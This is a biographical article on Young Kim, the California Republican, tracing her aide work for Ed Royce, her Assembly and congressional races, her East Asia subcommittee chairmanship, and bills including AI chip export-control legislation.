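# Young Kim: from congressional aide to chair of the House subcommittee on East Asia

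## Early life, education and two decades on Ed Royce's staff

Young Kim, born in Incheon, South Korea, on 18 October 1962, is a Republican politician who has represented part of Southern California in the US House of Representatives since 3 January 2021. From about 1990 until 2013 she worked for Ed Royce, who was first a California state senator and then a member of Congress. She won a seat in the California State Assembly in 2014 and lost it in 2016. She narrowly lost a race for Congress in 2018 and won the rematch in 2020. Since 2023 she has chaired the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that covers East Asia, which was called the Indo-Pacific subcommittee until the end of 2024 and is now the East Asia and Pacific subcommittee. In November 2026 she lost her seat to Ken Calvert, another sitting Republican. The Associated Press called the race a rare general election contest between two incumbents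 of the same party (*Republican Ken Calvert wins reelection to U.S. House in California's 40th Congressional District*, 2026). Her term ends on 3 January 2027.

Such a contest is possible because California uses a top-two primary. All the candidates for a seat run in a single primary, whatever their party, and the first two go on to the general election in November. Both finalists can come from the same party, as Kim and Calvert did when they advanced in June (CBS News, *Ken Calvert and Young Kim advance in race for California's 40th Congressional District*, 2026).

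American states also redraw their electoral districts, normally once a decade after the census, so that each holds about the same number of people. This redistricting can give a member of Congress friendlier voters, more hostile ones, or a colleague as an opponent. In California, an independent commission ordinarily draws the map, and its 2021 draft made Kim's district less Democratic, according to Jewish Insider's *Is Young Kim the future of the GOP?* (2021). In 2025 the state's voters approved Proposition 50, a ballot measure that replaced the congressional map with one favoring Democrats and put Kim and Calvert in the same district.

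In Congress, most of the early work on a bill happens in committees, which divide their subjects among subcommittees. The chair of a subcommittee calls its hearings, picks the topics and most of the witnesses, and can push a bill toward a vote in the full committee. Chairs come from the majority party because the House organizes its committees by vote at the start of each two-year Congress, and the majority wins those votes. The minority's leader on a panel, called the ranking member, can question witnesses and write bills but does not control the schedule.

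### From Incheon to a business degree

Accounts differ on where Kim grew up. Spectrum News (2023) reported that she lived in Incheon, a port city west of Seoul, until the end of elementary school, while an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2021) places her childhood in Seoul itself. According to both, her family then moved to Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific. The reposted article dates their departure from Korea to 1975. Kim was about 12 and spoke no English.

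Kim's older sister, then serving in the US Army, already lived on Guam with her husband. Kim told Spectrum News that she arrived six months before her parents and began learning English with her brother-in-law's help. When her parents came, she translated for them at the grocery store and the driver's license office. Many years later, she did similar work on a larger scale as an aide to Royce, helping Korean speakers and a congressional office understand each other.

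She finished junior high school on Guam and went to high school in Hawaii, then moved to Los Angeles for a bachelor's degree in business administration at the University of Southern California. She received the degree in 1985, according to her Biographical Directory of the United States Congress entry, which appears in Voteview's *KIM, Young (1962-)*.

Kim began her career in business. According to *For the longest time, the Republican Party has been the party of opportunities*, a profile from the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, she was a financial analyst at First Interstate Bank and then controller, the person in charge of the accounts, at JK Sportswear Manufacturing. She and her husband then opened a company that made women's clothing. A 2018 campaign report on the website of Good Morning America places her time owning or managing businesses before 1990, which would leave about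 five years for all of it. Her political biography has included "small business owner" ever since. The description is accurate, though she spent much less time in business than the two decades she spent on Royce's staff.

### The job with Royce

Kim gave the fullest account of how she got into politics in a 2021 Roll Call interview, *For Young Kim, it all began with 'Atlas Shrugged'*. In 1990 she was at home after the birth of her second daughter and preparing to return to work. Her husband ran a nonprofit, the Korean American Coalition, and had known Royce for some years. At an event, she and Royce talked about hobbies, and she told him she had read *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's novel in praise of capitalism, in high school. Two days later Royce's office offered her a job.

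Kim recalls Royce saying he wanted to hire her because she and her husband were "well connected in the Asian community" and he wanted help becoming more involved in it. She started in his state Senate district office and moved with him to Congress after he won a seat in 1992.

Her title there was director of community relations and Asian affairs, a district job based in Orange County rather than Washington. District staff meet constituents, hear complaints, and get their employer to the right events, but do little of the drafting and negotiating that people usually associate with Congress. By Kim's account, she picked Royce up from the airport when he flew home, and a weekend meant at least six events. She also formed the Asian Pacific Congressional Advisory Council, which, as its name suggests, gave Royce a standing group to consult in a district where about a third of residents were Asian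 American.

Kim hosted a weekly talk show on KSCI, a local television station, with guests who discussed relations between the United States and Asia or matters of interest to Korean Americans. She spoke mostly in Korean, which she says improved her command of the language, and sometimes in English with Korean subtitles. The Ripon Society gives the program's name as "LA Seoul with Young Kim" and also lists a radio show, "Radio Seoul." Royce was an occasional guest, and these appearances let him reach voters who did not follow English-language news. The show also put Kim in front of those voters every week, years before she ran for office.

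Such posts were once unusual for Korean Americans. The Los Angeles Times (2016) recalled that in the early 1990s, newspapers in Los Angeles's Koreatown treated each appointment of a Korean American legislative aide as a triumph. By 2016 there were many more such aides. The Times described them as the "eyes and ears" of elected officials and gave Kim as an example of an aide whose job had led to elected office.

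Accounts differ on how long Kim worked for Royce. Several say 21 years, and the article on her House website spreads those years over both his state Senate and congressional service. Royce said "almost 20 years" in his 2018 endorsement, which the campaign site Young Kim for Congress published. The Biographical Directory is more exact, listing her as staff to United States Representative Royce from 1993 to 2013. That is 21 years counting both the first and last calendar years, and it excludes her time with him in the state Senate. If Kim did start in 1990, she worked for Royce for about 23 years in all.

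### The North Korean Human Rights Act

Kim told Roll Call that while on Royce's staff she was "able to help [Royce] push through" the North Korean Human Rights Act of 2004 and its later renewal. She explained that North Korean defectors and refugees lived in the district, where their situation had become a big issue.

In the House's final debate on 4 October 2004, a supporter said the Act clarified that North Koreans could apply for refugee status and asylum in the United States (Congressional Record, 2004). The clarification was needed because South Korea's constitution treats North Koreans as its own citizens, so American officials could argue that they already had a safe country to go to. The Act also pressed China to let the United Nations refugee agency reach North Koreans hiding there. Royce stressed radio in his own statement that day. The Act called for American broadcasts into North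 Korea to rise to twelve hours a day and asked the government to report on its efforts to get information into the country, including by supplying radios. It also stated Congress's view that human rights should remain a key element in future negotiations with North Korea.

Jim Leach, an Iowa Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific, a forerunner of the one Kim chairs, sponsored the bill. Leach said it grew out of two and a half years of hearings at which survivors of the North Korean regime told his subcommittee what they had lived through, according to *House Bill Aims to Improve Human Rights Situation in North Korea* (2004). The House passed the bill by unanimous voice vote on 21 July 2004. The Senate amended and passed it on 28 September, the House accepted the changes on 4 October, and President George W. Bush signed it two weeks later.

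Royce cosponsored the bill when Leach introduced it. He also chaired the US-Republic of Korea Interparliamentary Exchange, which brings together legislators from the two countries, and had led delegations to Seoul that met defectors. In his July statement, also in the Congressional Record (2004), he quoted at length from a former North Korean party official who had told the Asia subcommittee about life in a prison camp. According to the record, at least some of his evidence came from hearings in Washington and meetings in Seoul. Neither Orange County nor Kim appears in it.

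That does not refute her account, because members of Congress seldom thank district aides on the House floor, and a congressman with North Korean refugees among his constituents would have heard about them from the aide he paid to know that community. But the only evidence of Kim's part in the law is her own statement, made 17 years later. The Act authorized its programs for only a few years at a time, and Congress extended it in both 2008 and 2012, while she was on the staff. Her reference to the renewal is even vaguer, since she did not specify which extension she meant.

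Kim told Jewish Insider that her husband's parents defected from North Korea, and she described speaking out on human rights there as "the cornerstone" of her foreign affairs work. That work has since included her own bills on Korea.

### Radio Free Asia

The second law concerned Radio Free Asia, which Royce had praised in 2004. The broadcaster is a private nonprofit corporation that Congress funds to supply news to countries whose governments restrict it, including China, North Korea, Vietnam and Burma. Congress authorized it temporarily in 1994, hoping that the spread of democracy would soon make it unnecessary, and had to keep extending the authorization. In 2010 the authorization was due to expire on 30 September.

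*Public Law 111-202* (2010) removed the cutoff date for funding Radio Free Asia. It also required notice before any agreement over transmitters or other resources that would significantly reduce the station's broadcasting. The law authorized spending but did not guarantee any money, and Congress still had to vote the funds each year, about $37 million in 2010.

Kim said this mattered for staff morale, because Radio Free Asia employees could never be sure of having a job the following year. She said that people in the Vietnamese and Korean communities who worked on human rights used the station to get information into closed countries, and that "we" in Royce's office concluded it should be permanent.

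The House debate of 30 June 2010 bears out part of this. The Congressional Record's *Permanent Radio Free Asia Authorization Act* (2010) identifies Royce as the author of the House companion, the bill matching the Senate's. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the Florida Republican who led for the minority, said Royce had worked on the issue "for a number of years." She argued, much as Kim later did, that the recurring deadline made it hard to hire long-term staff. Royce spoke of leases and equipment, which a station can contract for more cheaply when it expects to exist in five years, and of the signal a deadline sent to governments hoping to outlast the broadcasts.

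The bill that became law came from Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, rather than Royce. Lugar introduced it on 11 March 2010 with four Democrats and one other Republican (U.S. Senate, *To permanently authorize Radio Free Asia, and for other purposes*, 2010). He said in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that press freedom was getting worse in the countries Radio Free Asia served, and that he wanted the station to have the same legal standing as Radio Free Europe. No one opposed the bill in the House debate, and it passed under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. President Obama signed it on 13 July.

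Kim said she was "proud to have been a part of" the law, which a district aide who brought in constituents' views could fairly say. Her claim that "we got the idea" of extending the program is harder to accept, since Congress had extended it repeatedly and a senator from Indiana arrived at the same remedy. Royce's long interest is documented, but his Orange County office's contribution is known only from Kim. The 2018 endorsement called her a "key advisor and community liaison," and her official biography, as carried by the Korea Economic Institute, says she advised on foreign policy. Both support a general advisory role, but neither shows that she contributed to a particular bill.

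### What Royce's committee work could teach

Royce sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee throughout his time in Congress. He chaired its Africa subcommittee from 1997 to 2005, and by 2010, with Republicans in the minority, he was ranking member on the subcommittee for terrorism, nonproliferation and trade. He became chairman of the full committee in January 2013, the year Kim left, so she was on his staff for very little of his chairmanship.

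Even from a district office, Kim could see from the two laws how much a chair matters. In 2004 Leach chaired the Asia subcommittee and could keep calling North Korean witnesses until he had enough material for a bill. In 2010 Royce had worked on Radio Free Asia for years but did not control the calendar, and a senator's version became law instead of his. Kim would also have learned firsthand which foreign policy issues brought people in Orange County to meetings. She would not have learned much about drafting bills or bargaining over amendments, which happened in Washington.

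It was Royce who suggested, in 2012, that she run for the Assembly. She left his staff the following year to do it.

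## The California Assembly and two races against Gil Cisneros, 2014–2020

Kim's first opponent was Sharon Quirk-Silva, a Fullerton Democrat who held the 65th district in the California State Assembly, the 80-member lower house of the state legislature. Between 2014 and 2020 Kim ran in four general elections in and around northern Orange County, two against Quirk-Silva and two against Gil Cisneros, a Democratic newcomer. She won once and lost once against each. The table uses certified counts from the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote Summary Pages* for 2014, 2016 and 2018. The 2020 votes are from JoinCalifornia, an online election archive, on its pages *Gil Cisneros* and the one for Kim.

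| Election | Kim | Opponent | Kim's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Assembly | 42,376 (54.6%) | Quirk-Silva 35,204 (45.4%) | +9.2 points |
| 2016, Assembly | 69,941 (46.8%) | Quirk-Silva 79,654 (53.2%) | −6.5 points |
| 2018, US House | 118,391 (48.4%) | Cisneros 126,002 (51.6%) | −3.1 points |
| 2020, US House | 173,946 (50.6%) | Cisneros 169,837 (49.4%) | +1.2 points |

### Unseating Quirk-Silva in 2014

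The race in the 65th district mattered to both parties because it could help decide whether Democrats kept their two-thirds majority in the Assembly. Democrats held 55 seats going into election night, according to CalWatchdog's *Early Returns* (2014), one more than California requires to raise taxes or put a constitutional amendment on the ballot. Democratic Party committees spent nearly $2 million in the last month to protect Quirk-Silva, while the state Republican Party put more than $650,000 into Kim's campaign in October (Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Sharon Quirk-Silva concedes in O.C. Assembly race* (2014)).

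The Democratic money seems to have changed few votes. Kim finished 9.4 points ahead of the Democratic incumbent in the June primary, in which they were the only candidates, and won by 9.2 points in November. She was one of three Republicans who unseated Democratic Assembly members that year, and the election left Democrats with 52 seats, two short of a two-thirds majority.

CalWatchdog attributed the Democrats' trouble across the state to low turnout and a weak campaign for governor. Jerry Brown, the Democratic incumbent, was heading for an easy reelection, which gave the party's occasional voters little reason to vote. Fewer than 78,000 people voted in Kim's race, compared with almost twice as many two years later, when she lost.

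### One term in Sacramento

Kim served in the Assembly from 1 December 2014 to 30 November 2016. With 52 seats, the Democrats could pass ordinary bills without Republican votes, so a first-term Republican had little influence over most legislation. She had more influence on taxes, where the majority now needed at least two Republican votes.

Her main positions were conventional for a California Republican. In her first campaign, she opposed a state law that let transgender students use the bathrooms and join the sports teams that matched their gender identity. She argued that the law could require new school facilities and would be unfair in girls' sports. Her 2016 platform opposed changes to Proposition 13, the 1978 measure that limits property taxes.

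She also kept working on the Korean American causes she had supported while working for Royce. When Japanese Prime Minister Shinzo Abe visited the United States in 2015, Kim joined a protest at Pershing Square in downtown Los Angeles. She spoke about the "comfort women," whom Japan's military forced into sexual slavery before and during the Second World War, and demanded an apology from the Japanese government. The Assembly has no power over relations with Japan, but the issue mattered a great deal to many of the Korean Americans she had worked with as an aide.

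### The 2016 rematch

Quirk-Silva returned to teaching, then ran again in 2016 and won the June primary by 8.6 points. In a campaign release published by Voice of OC, *Final Vote Count Widens Quirk-Silva Victory Total*, she called the 2014 result "a skewed, outlier election dominated by conservative voters" and predicted that a presidential election would bring out a more typical electorate.

The certified count from the California Secretary of State largely supports her. Kim gained 27,565 votes over her 2014 total, but Quirk-Silva, the Democrat, gained 44,450, about 62% of the additional votes.

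The mix of voters had also changed. About 79,000 people voted in the June 2016 primary, roughly as many as in November 2014, but Kim went from winning by nine points to losing by almost nine, so turnout alone cannot explain the swing. In June 2016 the Democrats still had a contest for their presidential nomination, while Donald Trump had no rivals left for the Republican one. Kim did somewhat better in November, when supporters of both parties had a reason to vote.

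Republicans did worse across the area that year. Royce, whose congressional district also included Fullerton, won by 37 points in 2014 and by 14 in 2016. His margin fell by more than Kim's, though he faced different opponents in the two years and she faced the same one. He kept his seat because his 2014 margin had been much larger than hers.

Kim conceded on 17 November, congratulating Quirk-Silva on a "very tough and hard fought campaign victory" (Rafu Shimpo's *Quirk-Silva Defeats Kim, Retakes 65th District Seat*). Two other Republican members lost their seats, which brought the Democrats back to 55.

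### Running for Royce's seat

In February 2017 Kim announced a campaign for the Orange County Board of Supervisors, the county's governing body. When Royce announced in January 2018 that he would retire from Congress, she immediately dropped the county race and ran for his seat in the 39th district, which covered parts of Orange, Los Angeles and San Bernardino counties. Royce endorsed her the day after his announcement.

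Seventeen candidates entered the June primary. Kim won 21.2% of the vote and Cisneros 19.4%, according to the California Secretary of State. Another Republican, Phil Liberatore, came third with 14.3%, 7,212 votes behind Cisneros. Only the top two candidates advanced, so the Democrats would have had no candidate in November if Liberatore had overtaken Cisneros. The seven Republicans took 53% of the vote and the six Democrats 45%, so Kim had some reason to think the district still leaned Republican.

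Cisneros was a Navy veteran and former shipping manager at Frito-Lay who had won $266 million in the state lottery and become a philanthropist. He campaigned for universal health care and legal status for immigrants brought to the country as children. He raised $11.1 million, including $8.8 million of his own money, while Kim raised $2.5 million, according to Voice of OC (2018).

Kim tried to keep her distance from Trump. She opposed his administration's policy of separating migrant families at the border and talked instead about the state's 12-cent gas tax increase. The legislature had passed it in April 2017, a few months after Kim lost her seat and the Democrats regained their two-thirds majority.

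Stu Spencer, who had managed Ronald Reagan's campaigns, told Voice of OC that none of this could have saved her, because the election was "a referendum on Trump." Democrats won all seven of Orange County's congressional seats, taking four from Republicans, which makes it hard to blame any one candidate. But in 2016 Hillary Clinton had carried the 39th district while Royce held it comfortably, so some voters there had rejected Trump and still backed a Republican for Congress. Kim had Royce's endorsement but not the advantages of incumbency.

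Republicans had also been losing ground in the district. In 2012 they led voter registration by seven points. By the 2018 election Democrats led 34% to 33.4%, and the share of voters registered with no party had grown from 23% to 29%. Mike Moodian, a political scientist at Chapman University in Orange County, considered Kim a formidable candidate because people knew her from the Assembly and from Royce's office. He credited the result to the Democrats' turnout effort and to money that came in late.

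### How the 2018 lead disappeared

Kim led by 7,941 votes at 9 p.m. on election night and by 9,398 early the next morning, according to JoinCalifornia. Her lead fell to 3,871 by the end of that day and kept shrinking with nearly every update, to 2,672 on 9 November, 839 on 13 November and 122 on 14 November. The next day Cisneros led by 941. He was ahead by 6,433 by 24 November, and his certified margin was 7,611 (California Secretary of State).

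A reversal like this comes from the order in which California counts its ballots. County officials check mail ballots as they arrive and publish the first totals soon after the polls close, so early mail votes appear first. Ballots that people drop off on election day, or that arrive in the mail afterward, take longer because officials still have to verify them. The Los Angeles Times (2018) called it a firmly established pattern that the last votes counted almost always favor Democrats. The state's most reliable Republicans tended to be older white homeowners, who sent in their ballots before most other Californians did. The pattern became stronger as more people voted by mail.

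Kim treated the change as suspicious. She said that the uncounted ballots must "nearly match" those already counted, and that anything well outside those percentages "could reflect foul play." But the remaining ballots came from late voters, who had leaned Democratic in election after election, so it was not reasonable to expect them to match the earlier count as a random sample of all the votes would.

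Kim accused Cisneros's side of harassing and intimidating vote counters (Fox News' *Young Kim accuses opponent Gil Cisneros of vote counter harassment*). Each campaign accused the other's observers of misconduct, which the Los Angeles Times called common in a close count. Kim also made a far more serious charge, that the Los Angeles County registrar had rebuked a Cisneros operative, whom she did not name, for "physical ballot tampering," which is a crime.

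A spokesman for the registrar's office contradicted her, telling the Los Angeles Times that no one had reported any attempt to alter ballots, and the registrar, Dean Logan, said his office had not dealt with anything related to ballot tampering (ABC7). Orange County's registrar, Neal Kelley, had seen no evidence of tampering either. Kim's campaign declined to comment to the Times or supply evidence. The Times called her allegations baseless and compared them to Trump's, as it did similar ones from Mimi Walters, a Republican congresswoman who was losing the neighboring district.

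Earlier in the count, when Cisneros was behind, his own campaign had alleged that "questionable tactics" may have suppressed the vote in Latino precincts, OC Weekly reported. He did not accuse anyone of altering ballots.

On 14 November, when she led by 122 votes, Kim was in Washington for Congress's orientation for new members. She called Cisneros to concede on the evening of 17 November. In her public message, she said that both sides had worked hard and that it was time to come together. In another passage, quoted in CNN's *Democrat Gil Cisneros defeats Republican Young Kim in California's 39th District* (2018), she took the closeness of the race as a sign that her message had "resonated," and neither passage mentions fraud.

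### Winning a district that Biden carried

Kim announced in April 2019 that she would run again, and Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, quickly supported her. Spencer had warned after the 2018 defeats that Republicans would struggle to win back seats like this one if Trump was the nominee again, and Trump was renominated in 2020. Joe Biden led Trump in the district by about 10 points, but Kim beat Cisneros by 4,109 votes. Only four of California's 53 districts voted for one party for president and the other for the House (Bloomberg Government's *Four California Districts Split Tickets for President, Congress*).

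Money was the clearest difference from 2018. Kim raised about $1.5 million more than Cisneros, according to LAist's *Four Lessons From The Southern California House Seats Republicans Reclaimed In 2020*. In their first race, he had outspent her nearly six to one. Fred Whitaker, the county Republican chair, said candidates needed the money to compete on television in an expensive market, and that much Democratic money had gone to the Midwest to defeat Trump. Spending by outside groups still favored Cisneros, so Kim's overall advantage was smaller than her fundraising lead. But she could now reach most voters herself, instead of leaving them to hear about her campaign mainly from Cisneros.

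Turnout in 2020 was almost 100,000 votes higher than in 2018, with Kim gaining about 55,600 votes and Cisneros about 43,800. Higher turnout had hurt Kim in 2016, and many people in both parties expected it to help Democrats again. LAist suggested that 2018 had been unusual because Trump was not on the ballot, the Republican candidate for governor had little chance, and many Republicans stayed home. When they returned in 2020, the district was closely divided.

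Republicans disagreed about how much credit Trump deserved. Torunn Sinclair of the National Republican Congressional Committee, the party's House campaign arm, told LAist that he had helped by bringing people out to vote. Sam Oh, the consultant who ran Kim's campaign, had tried to keep the race from becoming a vote on Trump. Oh told KQED that "we had a very good idea" how such seats would go if it came down to that. Both can be right, because Trump could bring out Republicans, but Kim also needed Biden voters to win a district that Trump lost by 10 points.

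She gave those voters some reasons to trust her. In June 2020 she criticized Trump for calling COVID-19 the "Kung Flu," which angered some Republicans. That month she also called demands to defund the police "irresponsible," while supporting more training and accountability for officers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans won half of California's U.S. House seats they lost in 2018* (2020), Republicans across the four districts accused Democrats of wanting to defund the police and of favoring socialism. Democrats called the accusations false, but the newspaper found that the attacks appeared to have worked with Asian American voters in Kim's district.

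Kim and her allies made a particular effort to reach Korean American voters. They registered them, ran phone banks and postcard drives in English, Korean and Chinese, and sent Korean-speaking volunteers to their homes. Over two years, the number of registered Korean American voters in the district rose by more than 40%, and the number who voted nearly doubled, rising by roughly 8,000 to 16,759. If these additional voters favored Kim by three to one, they gave her a net gain of about 4,000 votes, almost exactly her margin. But turnout rose by about 40% across the district, so many of them would probably have voted anyway.

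Karthick Ramakrishnan, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, attributed the wins to Republicans learning to pay more attention to Asian communities, whose votes they had seemed to take for granted (Do (2020), in *Making history*). National exit polls still showed Asian Americans favoring Biden, so Kim's campaign had to persuade people to vote for her even if they didn't support her party's presidential candidate. Her two decades of work in Orange County's Korean community made that easier for her than for most Republicans.

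Republican door-knocking during the pandemic also helped Kim. Democrats mostly did not canvass, citing public health guidance. T.J. Cox, a Democrat who lost a Central Valley seat that year, told the Los Angeles Times that canvassing could have made the difference in the 39th district as well as his own. As a losing candidate, Cox had an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible given Kim's margin of 1.2 points. Most of the other explanations are also plausible, and the vote totals cannot show which one decided the race.

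This time the late ballots helped Kim. She led by about 1,000 votes at the end of election night and by 4,145 on 13 November, when Cisneros conceded (Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Republican Young Kim wins election to U.S. House*). Republicans probably made up more of the late count than before because the pandemic and Trump had changed when each party's supporters voted. California mailed a ballot to every registered voter in 2020, and Democrats urged their supporters to return theirs early. Trump spent months attacking mail voting, which encouraged Republicans to vote in person or return their ballots late.

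### The first Korean American women in Congress

Kim, Michelle Steel and Marilyn Strickland were the first three Korean American women elected to Congress, as LAist reported, and all three were born in South Korea. Steel, a Republican, won the 48th district on the Orange County coast, and Strickland, a Democrat, won a seat in Washington state. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who is no relation, had won his seat in 2018, so none of the three was the first Korean American in Congress.

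Kim, Steel and David Valadao, who beat Cox in the Central Valley, were also the first Republicans since 1994 to unseat Democratic House members in California, according to an article on Kim's congressional website.

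## Committee posts and the chair of the East Asia subcommittee, 2021–2026

Kim joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Royce's old committee, in her first term and has served on it since. Her other posts changed as Republicans went from the minority to the majority.

| Congress | Committees | Leadership post |
|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2022) | Foreign Affairs; Small Business; Science, Space, and Technology | Ranking member of a Small Business subcommittee |
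| 118th (2023–2024) | Foreign Affairs; Financial Services | Chair, Indo-Pacific subcommittee |
| 119th (2025–2026) | Foreign Affairs; Financial Services; Select Committee on China | Chair, East Asia and Pacific subcommittee |

Kim became a subcommittee chair after only two years in Congress. Steve Chabot of Ohio, the senior Republican on the Asia panel, lost his seat in 2022, when the party won the House. Four Republicans who had ranked above Kim on that panel, among them Ann Wagner of Missouri and Andy Barr of Kentucky, then served under her. Ami Bera, the California Democrat who had chaired it, became her ranking member and still is.

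The Select Committee on China, formally the select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, investigates and makes recommendations but cannot send bills to the House floor, so Kim's legislation goes mainly through her other two committees.

When Kim first joined the Asia subcommittee, its title also included Central Asia and nonproliferation. As the Indo-Pacific subcommittee, it covered a region extending to India. The *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) give it the same region as the State Department's East Asia bureau, which handles China, Japan, the two Koreas, Southeast Asia, Australia and the Pacific islands. India now falls under a separate South and Central Asia subcommittee.

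The same rules give Kim's panel two subjects that are not tied to a region: the State Department bureaus that deal with economic growth, energy and the environment, and the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that lends to and invests in projects in developing countries. Kim's panel no longer covered India, but she had a clear claim to economic questions and used it.

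Kim's independence as subcommittee chair is limited because the full committee's chairman decides which bills to refer to her subcommittee and may take over any of its work. Michael McCaul of Texas chaired the full committee during Kim's first two years as subcommittee chair, and Brian Mast of Florida has chaired it since 2025.

### The chair at work

Early in 2023 Kim, now a subcommittee chair, urged Speaker Kevin McCarthy to invite South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol to address Congress. She had done similar work for Royce. Congressional leaders, who alone can issue such invitations, agreed. Yoon spoke to a joint meeting of Congress on 27 April 2023, during a state visit for the alliance's 70th anniversary, and mentioned Kim and the other Korean American members by name. The White House had already planned the visit, so an invitation was likely even without her request.

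In 2025, Kim worked on critical minerals, which are materials that an economy or a military needs and might have trouble getting. They include the rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. China refines most of the world's rare earths and tightened its export rules that April. Kim held a roundtable on critical minerals at the Nixon Library in Orange County and led a visit to the Mountain Pass mine in the California desert, according to her office. Mountain Pass, owned by MP Materials, is the only large rare earth mine in the United States.

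Neither event changed a law. But her subcommittee had also held a hearing on economic security in May 2025, and later that year she introduced the PROFIT Act, which covers economic security and competitiveness, as part of a wider State Department bill. Under the committee's rules, writing legislation for the bureaus it oversees is one of the few powers a subcommittee has outright.

Kim's ARMOR Act (H.R. 4233) concerns AUKUS, the 2021 defense pact among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since 2024 the three countries have been able to trade much of their military equipment without individual American licenses, but the State Department keeps a list of technologies that still need a license. The bill would make the department review that list regularly, giving companies and allied governments more chances to get items removed. The committee approved the bill and the House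 passed it in 2025.

The Uyghur Policy Act (H.R. 2635), which she led with Bera, concerns the mostly Muslim minority whom China has detained in large numbers in its Xinjiang region. It would have the State Department train diplomats in the Uyghur language, try to station Uyghur speakers at its posts in China, and press Beijing to release detainees and admit outside observers. It would not impose new sanctions. The House passed an earlier version in February 2024, which died when that Congress ended, and passed H.R. 2635 in 2025. The obstacle was the Senate, where a House subcommittee chair has little influence.

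Kim has mostly worked with Democrats on Korea. She and Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California introduced the Partner with Korea Act, which would set aside up to 15,000 work visas a year for South Korean professionals. She also joined Grace Meng of New York in seeking to reunite Korean Americans with relatives in North Korea. Most of these families have been apart since the Korean War of 1950–1953, so many of those still waiting are in their eighties or older. Congress can direct American diplomats to raise the matter, but reunions require North Korea's agreement.

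Her work on the Financial Services Committee has little to do with Asia. The Community Bank LIFT Act (H.R. 5276), which Kim introduced in 2025, would loosen a simplified rule for small banks. The rule lets a bank skip more complicated calculations if its capital, roughly the owners' money in the bank, is large enough compared with its total assets. When she introduced the bill, the required ratio was 9%. The bill would make regulators choose a figure between 6% and 8% and would open the rule to somewhat larger banks. A bank with $1 billion in assets now needs $90 million in capital to qualify and would need between $60 million and $80 million under the bill. Kim argues that this would free money for local lending. It would also leave banks with less capital to absorb losses. The committee approved the bill in 2025.

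### Who oversees the chip rules

The ARMOR Act would ease trade with allies, but most of the committee's recent work on export controls has aimed to keep advanced chips out of China. Export controls require a government license to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or forbid the sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them for commercial products that also have military uses, including the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of these processors come from the American company Nvidia.

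Kim's subcommittee covers China but does not oversee BIS. The committee's rules leave export licensing with the full committee and do not assign BIS to any subcommittee by name. In practice, the South and Central Asia subcommittee, chaired by Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, oversees the bureau. It held the hearing on the bureau's budget in June 2025. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), Huizenga described himself as chairman of the subcommittee that oversees BIS, and Democrats describe the arrangement the same way. It probably arose because the rules let the full committee's chairman assign additional matters to subcommittees.

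When Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified on 14 July 2026, Kim questioned him as a member of the full committee, within the five minutes the rules allow each member. BIS wanted Congress to double its budget, partly to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China. Kim raised two problems, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

Her first concern was that Chinese companies might obtain American-designed AI chips through overseas foundry subsidiaries. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but foundries in Asia make them, so a chip can go from factory to buyer without entering the United States. A rule based only on the shipping address will miss a Chinese parent company that buys through a subsidiary outside China. Officials have to find out who owns the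 buyer and where the chips will end up, which takes staff and information from abroad.

She also asked how far the government had got in aligning its controls on chipmaking equipment with those of allies such as Japan and the Netherlands. As Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the machines that produce advanced chips. If the United States alone restricts sales, American suppliers lose business and China can still buy some of what it needs from Japanese and Dutch companies. This question fits her subcommittee better than her other one, since persuading Japan is a matter of diplomacy.

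### The AI OVERWATCH Act

By then Kim had taken a side in a dispute between her committee and the Trump administration. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, with 25% of the money going to the US government. In January BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licenses for such sales and began reviewing applications case by case. The new rule capped shipments at half of each chip's American sales. That would still allow China nearly 900,000 chips of H200 strength, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, according to Khawam.

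Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would give Congress a say. As the committee approved it, the bill sorted chips into two tiers:

- For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license for China or another "country of concern." Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale.
- For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the department would have to refuse the license.

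The bill would also cancel existing licenses for these chips and make it easier for trusted American cloud companies to use them in friendly countries.

The first tier copies the law on foreign arms sales, and that law's history suggests that the tier would stop few shipments. A president can veto a resolution of disapproval, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions on arms sales but have never blocked a sale that way. Khawam argues that Congress's real influence comes earlier, when officials negotiate with committee leaders to avoid a public fight. The second tier's outright ban would not depend on resolutions or negotiations.

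David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the bill. He argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if it built its own, and that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei had gained customers because of strict controls. The bill's supporters replied that China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, so American sales would relieve its worst shortage. Some Republicans objected on more practical grounds. Darrell Issa of California, for example, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted any review done at the start of the application so that it would not delay production.

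The House Foreign Affairs Committee named Kim among the cosponsors who signed on when Mast introduced the bill. The committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that Barr and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted no and Issa voted "present." Kim therefore either voted yes or missed the vote. As a cosponsor, she is much more likely to have voted yes, though at least two members who voted on another bill that day did not vote on this one.

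Cosponsoring the measure put her at odds with a White House that was popular with Republican voters. But Mast led the effort, and the chairmen of the Intelligence Committee and the Select Committee on China also signed on.

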